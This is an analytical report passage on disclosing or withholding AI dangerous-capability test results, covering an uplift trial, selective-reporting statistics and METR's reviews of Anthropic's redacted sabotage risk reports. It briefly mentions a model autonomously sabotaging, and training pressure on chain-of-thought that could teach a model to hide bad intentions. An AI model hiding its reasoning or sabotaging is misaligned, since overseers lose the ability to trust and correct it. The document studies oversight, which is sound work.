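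Governments may know more, but they have their own reasons for secrecy. An American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction said in its published report that it had left out much about efforts to track al-Qaeda's weapons programme, because it feared the details would help the group evade those efforts.

### What one uplift study gave away

The novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured uplift, which is closely related to marginal harm. Only 5.2% of participants with AI models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence, so the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. In that analysis, AI access made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access might have slightly hindered beginners or helped them considerably, but it probably didn't triple their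 chances of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered.

The models were most useful for growing cells. In that task 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In a harder task that involved analysing DNA sequences, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

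The paper gives the design, the tasks, the standard for success and the results at each stage. The researchers also published their registered plan, statistical analysis plan and code. The public data don't include participants' chat logs, which the paper describes only in general terms. Before publication, an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether the paper itself would be dangerous.

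Readers learned a great deal from the published tables without seeing the logs. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants did far worse than either forecast, both with and without AI. A government that had relied on expert opinion, or on models' high scores in written biology tests, would have had good reason to reconsider.

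An attacker would have gained much less. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that together they didn't produce anything dangerous. Participants could switch between models from three companies, so an attacker can't tell from the success rates which company's models helped most. The stage-by-stage results do show where AI was useful and where it wasn't, which is the kind of information Lewis and colleagues worry about. But growing cells is ordinary laboratory work, and by late 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old.

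The trial shows that an uplift study can inform the public without becoming a guide for attackers, at least when its designers plan for publication from the start. It was an easy case, though, because the models helped only a little. The researchers warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. If one found that AI tripled the success rate, the same tables would be much more useful to governments but also more interesting to attackers.

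### Which hazards can someone fix?

Software companies can accept some risk from publication because most flaws eventually stop being useful to attackers. Dangerous findings in biology are much more likely to stay useful. AI evaluations can produce both kinds of finding, sometimes in the same report.

| Finding | Can anyone fix the weakness? | How fast? | Does the hazard expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
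| A flaw in a software product | Yes, whoever maintains the software | A median of 96 to 119 days in the Zero Day Initiative's sample, plus the time users take to install the patch | Mostly, except on devices that nobody updates |
| A weakness in a model that runs on the developer's computers | Yes, the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once | Potentially within days, but no good public figures exist | Usually for that model, though the same trick may work on others |
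| A weakness in a model that people have downloaded | Not in copies that people already have | Never, for those copies | Only when better models make the old one unattractive |
| A biological method or vulnerability | Only indirectly, through vaccines, treatments or checks on who can buy materials | Often years, if at all | No, and it may grow as tools become cheaper |

The details of a software flaw found during an AI test are dangerous mainly until users have installed a patch. The evaluator can immediately report that the test took place and how many serious flaws the model found, then release the details later. Anthropic, for example, has published hash commitments to the details of some flaws, which it plans to reveal after the flaws are fixed. A general description of the method does little harm, because companies and attackers already know that AI models can search code for flaws.

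When a report describes a weakness in a model's safeguards, the method for exploiting it is often the most sensitive part, since an attacker could repeat it and perhaps use it on a rival's model. A score that singles out one model as easy to misuse becomes less useful to attackers as other models catch up. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download matched closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. After that, attackers would learn less from a report naming the closed model, although they would have a wider choice of capable models.

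A biology test's score and most of its method can be public if the tasks are harmless stand-ins, as they were in Hong and colleagues' trial. Even the existence of a test could be revealing if its title named an obscure threat, but "a test of beginners' laboratory skills" reveals almost nothing. Transcripts with real hazardous advice are different, because even after a developer trains its model to refuse a question, the old answer still works for anyone who has a copy. A fixed release date therefore makes sense for a repaired browser flaw but not for these transcripts.

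### Evidence that would settle the question

Organisations that coordinate software disclosure could run the missing experiment on deadlines by randomly giving some companies 60 days and others 120, then comparing how quickly the companies repaired their flaws and how often attackers exploited those flaws. Investigators should also record whether attackers used AI, where they can tell. Lbath and colleagues point out that without this information, nobody can tell whether defenders are keeping up with attackers who use AI or whether hardly any attackers use it yet.

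For biology, repeating the novice trial with current models would show how much the models help. The new trial would need to be larger. If about 6.6% of people without AI finished, as in the first trial, it would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But even a perfect uplift trial can't measure the harm of publishing its results. To measure that harm, researchers could give everyone the same AI model and the same harmless tasks, then randomly give half of them the full report of an earlier study and the other half only its public summary. If the two groups did equally well, the case for withholding the rest of the report would be weaker.

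Developers monitor their models for dangerous requests, so they may already have some evidence of whether a report attracts people who want to cause harm. Studies with laboratory volunteers can't provide this evidence. A developer could count dangerous virology requests before and after publishing a report on its model's skill in virology, and compare the change with any change in requests about explosives over the same period. A rise only in the virology requests would be direct evidence of an attention hazard, provided the developer could distinguish attackers from journalists and researchers testing what they had read.

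## Does withholding distort the public record?

Governments, customers and other researchers judge AI models by the results they can see, so withholding a finding leaves them less informed, even when publishing it would be dangerous. How misleading the public record becomes depends more on how developers choose which results to withhold than on how many they withhold.

If a developer decides before testing to keep every virology transcript private, readers lose detail whatever the results are. If it instead waits for the results and withholds the alarming ones, readers see only the reassuring ones.

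Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose a clinic mails its patients a form asking how much they drink. If the post office loses a third of the forms at random, the rest still give a fair estimate of the average. But if heavy drinkers skip the question, the estimate will be too low, and sending more forms won't help because heavy drinkers will skip those too.

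### Two rules that withhold about the same amount

Suppose developers run 1,000 tests and one in five finds a dangerous capability. They withhold 90% of the dangerous results, and 30% of the others for commercial reasons, which leaves 20 dangerous results and 560 others published. A reader who counts the published results would conclude that 3.4% of tests (20 of 580) find a dangerous capability, when the true figure is 20%.

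Now suppose that the developers withhold 40% of their results whatever the outcome, perhaps by drawing lots before they start.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tests | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Withholding depends on the result: published | 20 | 560 | 3.4% |
| Withholding depends on the result: withheld | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Fixed 40% withheld: published | 120 | 480 | 20% |
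| Fixed 40% withheld: withheld | 80 | 320 | 20% |

The developers withhold nearly the same amount in both cases, 42% of results in one and 40% in the other. Even if they withheld 90% of results at random, about 20% of the 100 remaining results would show danger, though an estimate from so few results would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. When withholding depends on the results, the 580 that remain give a margin of only about one and a half points, but the estimate is centered on the wrong number.

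Readers could correct the error if they knew what percentage of each kind of result developers published. Dividing the 20 published dangerous results by 10%, and the 560 others by 70%, recovers the original 200 and 800. Without those rates, a reader who knew only that 420 results were missing could conclude that the share of dangerous results was between 2% and 44%. A reader who didn't know that any were missing would have no reason to doubt the published share of 3.4%.

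In this example, readers underestimate the danger almost sixfold even if every developer sincerely believes that it is protecting the public. Like the drug companies, the developers are reporting selectively, though with a better motive.

Developers would probably use a rule that withholds results by subject rather than at random. A developer might publish all its cyber results and none of its virology results. Readers would then know which subject was missing, and the share of published results that showed danger would be accurate for cyber. But readers couldn't apply that share to virology, which the developer may have excluded because it expected more danger there.

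A rule fixed in advance also can't account for unexpected results. The Australian team that altered the mousepox virus wanted to control mice, so a rule based on the subject might well have allowed publication. RAND's biosecurity framework addresses this with later ratings, but by then the researchers may know the results. Some withholding based on results is therefore hard to avoid, and how much it distorts the public record depends on what stays public.

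### What silence gives away

Withholding dangerous results more often than harmless ones also makes withholding a sign of danger. In the example, 180 of the 420 withheld results are dangerous. Anyone who learns that a developer has withheld a result, including an attacker, can therefore raise their estimate that it is dangerous from 20% to 43%.

Developers also withhold some harmless results for commercial reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a missing result is dangerous. If developers published every harmless result, every withheld result would be a dangerous one. If they withheld 90% of the harmless results as well, a missing result would reveal little, but the public would see only a tenth of them. This is awkward for advocates of openness, because the more harmless results a developer publishes, the more outsiders can infer from what it withholds.

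An omission is especially revealing when a developer usually publishes the result. If a developer had published virology scores for three models in a row but not for the fourth, readers would reasonably suspect a worrying score, even if the real reason was a missed deadline.

If a developer never mentions the test, no information gets out, but readers again believe the 3.4% figure. A rule that decides whether to withhold a result without considering what it is avoids both problems. Under the fixed 40% rule, a withheld result has the same 20% chance of being dangerous as any other, so the developer can admit to withholding it without revealing anything about it.

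### The unravelling argument

According to one argument in economics, withholding should matter little. If people assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, sellers will voluntarily disclose everything except perhaps the very worst news, which people will guess anyway.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can say as little as they like, but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Since buyers should always assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller may as well print the true number.

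Suppose three AI developers each test a model in virology and find that the models pose low, medium and high risk. The developer of the low-risk model publishes its result to reassure customers. Readers now know that the two silent developers have medium-risk or high-risk models, so the developer of the medium-risk model publishes too, to show that its model isn't the high-risk one. Readers can then infer that the remaining developer has the high-risk model. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked, nobody would need to force developers to publish a risk rating.

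Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer treats whatever is missing as unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

Real sellers often stay silent anyway. Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the reasons for this silence as one of the main theoretical questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, their review of disclosure research. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, summarise evidence from food labelling, where companies with healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily and others often don't. Compulsory labels reveal the unfavourable information and change what people buy.

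### Why silence doesn't unravel in AI testing

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. The buyer must even be able to verify a statement such as "I have told you everything I know". Readers of a model report can't tell whether a developer that says nothing about virology is withholding a bad result or never ran the test. Half of the developers that Ho and Berg examined said nothing about biological weapons tests.

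Disclosures must also be precise enough to check. Grossman notes that anyone can confirm a diamond's weight, but nobody can confirm a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. Meta's statement that it had found no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 is closer to the doctor's claim.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, say five facts out of twenty. The salesman reports the five most favourable. A perfectly sceptical buyer isn't fooled, because they assume the other fifteen are no better than the worst of the five, but they never find out how bad those fifteen are. A less sceptical buyer will assume the fifteen resemble the five. A government official who reads only the summary of a long model report is in a similar position.

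Withholding results can mislead readers because many people aren't sceptical enough about what is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants who had to act on these disclosures were too trusting about what was missing, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of AI reports rarely get that feedback, since they seldom learn what a withheld result was.

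In Grossman's apple example, disclosure has no drawback except revealing bad news, so only a seller with bad news stays silent. A responsible AI developer may stay silent because publication could help an attacker, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the result is worst. Readers who punish every silence therefore punish caution along with concealment, but excusing silence lets a developer with an embarrassing result claim to be cautious.

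### The Forum's exception for dangerous results

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biology tests, which sets out the three tiers of disclosure, explicitly allows disclosure to depend on the results. The Forum says that if the results show a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publicly share only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts think evaluators should be more open than usual when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability.

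The best defence of the threshold exception is that it restricts detail when detail is most dangerous. An attacker might learn a lot from an account of how a model helped a beginner, but would learn little from an account of how it failed to. Readers also need less proof of danger than of safety, because a developer that admits its model has crossed a threshold usually takes on extra safety work and so has less reason to invent the result. If developers had to publish everything they found, some might avoid the tests most likely to reveal dangerous capabilities.

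Whether the exception distorts the record depends on whether developers always publish the overall level of risk. If they do, readers of the 1,000 results in the example would count 200 dangerous ones and arrive at 20%, even if they learned nothing else about those 200. But the Forum says only that researchers may share the risk level, and it warns elsewhere that even a high-level finding could be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. Each time a developer withheld the risk level because of that warning, readers would count one fewer dangerous result.

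The exception also skews what researchers can learn about the tests themselves. They would have detailed methods and analysis for models that turned out to be safe but very little for dangerous ones, so they would struggle to tell which tests are good at detecting danger.

The experts who want more openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability give two reasons. First, the evaluator has looked for the capability and not found it, so publishing the evidence should carry less risk. Second, outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. Checking matters most for these claims because a developer may use one to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Google DeepMind's results on AI research tasks, for example, looked much more reassuring before the company let the model try each task several times.

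The argument that publication is safe holds only if the model really can't do the task. If the evaluators missed the capability, the detailed record might contain more advice useful to an attacker than they realised. A model that fails a whole task may also help with one stage of it. Evaluators can publish their methods, the number of attempts and the scores without publishing every transcript, and outsiders would still have most of what they need to spot a weak test.

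The two positions work well together. A developer would have to show its evidence to avoid extra safeguards, and could keep that evidence private only by accepting a public rating of "dangerous". This works only if the developer has to publish the rating and someone else can check which side of the threshold a result falls on. If a developer doesn't say what result would cross its threshold, as OpenAI didn't for o3, it can choose whichever side suits it.

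### When danger is good for business

Readers of AI test results can be less sure which way any bias runs than doctors reading a company's drug trial. A company selling a painkiller almost never gains by announcing that the drug damages the heart, so if the trial record is wrong, the true harms are probably worse than reported.

An AI developer has reasons to hide a dangerous capability, because the finding can delay a release, lead to expensive safeguards or attract regulators. But the same finding may impress customers and investors. A model that can break into a computer network can also find weaknesses in a customer's network, and companies pay for that. Anthropic's research on turning patches into exploits gave software companies a useful warning, but it also showed how capable Anthropic's product was.

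If developers preferred to publish dangerous results because they were more exciting, the public record would overstate how often tests find danger. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tests found danger, and developers withheld 10% of those results and 60% of the others. They would publish 180 dangerous results and 320 others, so readers would conclude that 36% of tests find danger instead of 20%. Only 4% of the withheld results would be dangerous, so a reader who assumed that withheld results were dangerous would be wrong about most of them.

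The direction of the distortion may differ by subject. Cyber skills have a legitimate market, whereas hardly any honest customer wants help with a biological weapon. Developers therefore seem more likely to advertise dangerous skills found in cyber tests and to play down those found in biology tests. But this is a guess about motives, and drug companies do want models with general skill in biology. The same developer might stress a model's skill in one document and its limits in another.

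Economists have studied what sellers do when they can't tell what their audience wants. Hotz and Xiao's *Strategic Information Disclosure* (2006) shows that when customers want different things from a product, a company may keep the product's quality secret even if the product is good and disclosure is free. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng's *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a related result about companies that dislike risk.

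Their argument can be illustrated with an AI company that doesn't know whether investors or regulators will matter more to its future. If it publishes a very high score on a cyber test, it gains 10 points if investors matter more and loses 10 if regulators do. A very low score has the opposite effect, and a middling score changes little either way. If the company says nothing, its audience can't tell whether the score was very high or very low, and reacts to the average of the two. Silence and disclosure have the same average result for the company, but silence is much less risky. Companies with extreme results therefore stay silent, while companies with middling results publish.

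If AI developers behaved like this, the public record would lack both the most and the least dangerous results. Bond and Zeng cite research that found that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them. These findings could have other explanations. A famous school, for example, may not need to advertise. The fit with AI is also imperfect, because a developer knows that both investors and regulators will read its report and is uncertain only about whose reaction will have the larger financial effect.

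Still, the unravelling argument weakens further if some developers want to look more dangerous and others want to look less so. Buyers can treat an unlabelled box of apples as empty because every seller wants to claim more apples. If developers' aims differ, readers don't know what "the worst" is, so a developer loses less by saying nothing.

### The least that must be public

The public record can stay unbiased even if developers publish much less than their full results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for how much to tell the public when outside evaluators assess a developer's models, from nothing to detailed reports. If the evaluators publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but outsiders can't judge the review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix what it found. If they announce only that a review took place, readers still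 don't know what it found. In the worked example, readers would know that developers had run 1,000 tests, but the share that found danger could be anything from none to all.

A standard rating fills that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that one could help readers compare developers and track each one over time, as long as the reviews are similar enough. Three grades might be enough, such as "little or no help", "some help" and "serious help", each defined before testing. The evaluator would publish a grade for every test, in the same format and at about the same length, so that an entry's length didn't reveal the result.

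A rating this crude can still be useful. Erlei and colleagues gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and let them delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score, they avoided the poor systems much more often than when they saw neither. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when most of the systems were poor.

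The researchers meant this condition to represent selective disclosure in real markets, but every system in the experiment displayed the same kind of score. In a real market, the seller of a poor system could display something more flattering. The result therefore supports disclosing a little information about every system more strongly than it supports letting sellers choose what to disclose. The experiment also studied ordinary users choosing a tool, rather than governments judging a catastrophic risk.

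Before testing, developers would also need to publish their rule for withholding details. Afterward, they would need to report how often they had used it, with separate counts for details withheld because they were hazardous and for commercial reasons. If the rule allowed an exception for surprises, readers could see whether developers used it rarely or routinely.

A compulsory rating can also distort behaviour. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in healthcare influenced doctors and patients but also led to "risk selection", in which providers can improve their scores by avoiding the sickest patients. A developer could similarly choose easy tests, or skip testing in areas where it expected a bad rating. The ratings won't mean much unless someone decides which tests belong in the record before anyone knows the results.

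Sometimes even a grade would be dangerous, because it would tell attackers which model to use. In that case, an outside body could pool the results. Without naming the models, it might announce that six developers had run 60 tests in half a year and that 12 of the tests had found a model could seriously help attackers. Readers would get the correct rate of 20%, and attackers would learn only that at least one model was dangerous. However, customers couldn't use the figure to choose a safer model, and the public couldn't hold any particular developer responsible. Pooling also fails if only one developer runs that kind of test.

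In that case the developer could delay the grade until it had fixed the weakness or restricted the model. It would have to delay its reassuring grades by the same amount, or anyone could identify the alarming ones by their lateness.

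## Can outsiders check what is withheld?

When a developer publishes only a grade for a test, readers have to trust that the evidence supports it. An outside reviewer can check the evidence and attest that it does, or approved researchers can check it themselves through tiered access. Attestation involves fewer people, so leaks are less likely, but tiered access lets a second expert catch the first one's mistakes.

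### How STREAM treats omissions

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, accepts an attestation in place of publication. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a model report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it |
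| Model elicitation (how evaluators get the model's best performance) | 3 | Which version they tested and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and who disagreed with it |

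No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers and another three only when an AI model does. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. Evaluators get half a point for saying that their human graders mostly agreed, and the full point if they also give a statistic that measures the agreement.

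One criterion calls for a sample question and answer from every test, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. In an invented example, the question asks for a laboratory protocol, and black boxes cover the organism and the property to be changed. The answer marks where four steps were removed and gives their length, about 600 words. The report also gives the question's difficulty, which was average for the test. Readers can see that the model had to write a long, organised procedure, but not whether the procedure would work.

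Under STREAM, developers lose no points for omitting sensitive information if they confirm in the model report that they gave it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria where they expect this to happen most, but developers can do it for any detail they reasonably believe the public shouldn't have.

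This rule shows whether a developer is withholding a transcript only from the public or from everyone. But its value depends on what the reviewer says. If an institute confirmed only that it had received the questions, readers would still not know whether the questions were any good.

Outsiders can't learn whether a test is sound from its STREAM score either, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have the information they need to spot the flaws. When a developer withholds that information, the reviewer may be the only outsider who has it, so the reviewer has to judge the test as well as confirm that the material exists.

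### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked an outside reviewer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to remove. METR responded with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

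METR's staff compared the complete report with the redacted one. They also read a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. They judged the redactions on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's verdict in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on training, differences between models and internal research, all marked in the public version |
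| Justification | Do Anthropic's public reasons hold up? | Yes, the passages were commercially sensitive or could aid misuse |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness reasonable? | Yes, publishing them would have done little for openness or safety, or made matters worse |
| Materiality | Did any redaction matter to METR's assessment of the report's claims? | Yes, those on how much the models differed from one another |

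The materiality question is the most useful to readers because its answer shows whether the redactions hide part of the argument. In this case they did. Anthropic argued partly from the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and the evidence included a secret estimate of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a sentence to the public report saying that it had shared this estimate with METR. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so readers learned only that METR had seen it.

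METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and given a reason for each in a footnote. Four were for "intellectual property protection" and one for "public safety reasons". METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Otherwise it accepted all five redactions. With labels like these, readers could distinguish commercial redactions from safety ones.

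METR also labelled its own omissions by marking some of its objections as resolved through private correspondence. For example, it had complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why the model had become less likely to refuse to help with safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection. Readers know that private evidence changed METR's mind, but they can't check whether it justified the change.

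However, a reviewer who examines only redactions can miss evidence that was never in the report. Anthropic privately told METR several things that the March report didn't mention, and METR didn't assess whether the report should have included them. This mattered more in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in that section, but it had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees. METR again didn't review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. A developer that summarises its evidence in a sentence withholds as much as one that redacts it, but leaves no redactions for a reviewer to count.

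These reviews are also better evidence about trade secrets than about hazards. Four of the five redactions in March were commercial. All three reviews concerned what a model might do on its own or how well it could automate research, and none dealt with a transcript in which a model helped someone with a weapon.

METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on negotiating the agreements, says METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information. METR then prepared a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarised its findings across all four. The public can't compare the public report with the private ones. To judge it, readers would need to know what kinds of findings went only into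 the private reports, and whether METR or the company made that choice.

### The Paraphrase Project

Tiered access goes further than attestation because it lets other researchers reach their own conclusions. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes one such system, built for the Paraphrase Project. The project began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop. They found that AI protein-design tools could defeat the screening software that DNA companies use to catch dangerous orders.

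The researchers followed software security practice and had the flaw patched before they disclosed it. They spent 10 months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others on ways to test and patch the software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches. According to Microsoft, the patches made screening "significantly more AI-resilient". That is not a complete fix, so the details could presumably still help an attacker.

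Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted to limit what was released. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now controls access to them.

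A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS with their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. It can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this arrangement permanently.

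The arrangement avoids the problem that made redaction unworkable in the bird flu dispute, where no agency would distribute the withheld details. The Paraphrase team had a custodian, rules and money in place when the paper came out. The endowment should also reduce the risk of a staff shortage like the one that stopped Europe's drug regulator from publishing trial reports for years. A single gift probably gives Microsoft less influence over IBBIS than annual grants would, because Microsoft has no future payments to withhold. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

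Outsiders can't tell from the rules alone whether the right people get access. They would need to know how many people applied, how many the committee approved, how long decisions took and why it rejected the others. IBBIS could report this without revealing sensitive data. Outsiders would also need to know whether an approved researcher who found a mistake in the original work could say so publicly, despite having promised confidentiality.

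AI developers may be less willing than the Paraphrase team to hand over their evidence. The team had found a weakness in other organisations' software, so it had little to lose from scrutiny. A developer that deposited transcripts of its own model helping a beginner would give critics evidence against its product, and would probably want a say in who read them, as GSK had when researchers reanalysed Study 329. Under the Paraphrase Project's rules, requests go to IBBIS instead of the company that produced the data, so an AI developer would have to give up that control.

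### Why an attestation may not be enough

A reviewer can confirm that a developer ran a test as described and graded it correctly, but the test may still have been poor. Its questions may have had little to do with the threat, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to be sure that we can infer much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

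A reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion without thinking the developer has proved it. In a summary of its May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR based its view partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the model had been public for months without any reports of it automating an important field. A one-line attestation that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but would have given readers far too much confidence in the report.

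Reviewers also can't easily tell whether they have seen everything. In 2025, METR tried to find out by giving Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's capabilities could be. METR published the checklist but wasn't able to publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew one was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers. This was a good way to catch a false answer, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee's account is weak reassurance.

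The reviewer may also depend on the company it is reviewing. METR says on its *Risk Assessment* page that it accepts no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic could veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators.

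Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the dangers of advanced AI.

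METR's record counters some of this criticism. Anthropic reviewed all three reports before publication, but this led to only one change. In March, METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the 2026 reviews, that it was doing them, so people would have noticed if a review had never been published. METR also published a review in which it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

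Still, a veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR says it wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive details but not block a review. That would remove the veto, but Anthropic could still end METR's access, as Gyges points out.

The shortage of qualified reviewers may be harder to fix. METR didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and says it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. So the best-documented attestations about what an AI developer withholds don't cover the subjects where secrecy is easiest to justify.

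Other reviewers can do some of that work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. But the field is small enough that METR and SecureBio supply reviewers while their employees also helped write STREAM, the reporting standard. Demand is rising too, since executives of six technology companies pledged in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Training more reviewers would help, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

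### Why an audit can still support a secret claim

Investors rely on a company's audited accounts without reading its invoices because they accept that an accountant has checked enough of them. Anthropic makes a similar argument about AI. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. So it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic benefits from this argument because it gets to keep its secrets, but METR's reviews provide some independent support for it.

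The strongest support is that METR's questions uncovered errors that readers of the public reports could not have found. In 2025 METR asked whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions, which would make its chain of thought less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

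In 2026, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees in its survey thought Opus 4.6 had reached a certain threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the questionnaire, in which the most reassuring answer was a less than 50% chance that the model would reach the threshold within three months. The other 15 employees could all have chosen that answer while thinking the chance was 40%. The survey contained nothing hazardous, so Anthropic could have published the questionnaire, but the example shows how much a reviewer can learn from unpublished material.

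The public can also see some of the effects of a review. METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's original Opus 4.6 sabotage report and another of the revised version, and recommends that people read the first review. Two significant objections and six minor ones from the first review are absent from the second. Anyone can see what METR objected to before Anthropic made its changes, which wouldn't be possible if METR and Anthropic had settled everything in private and published only the final verdict.

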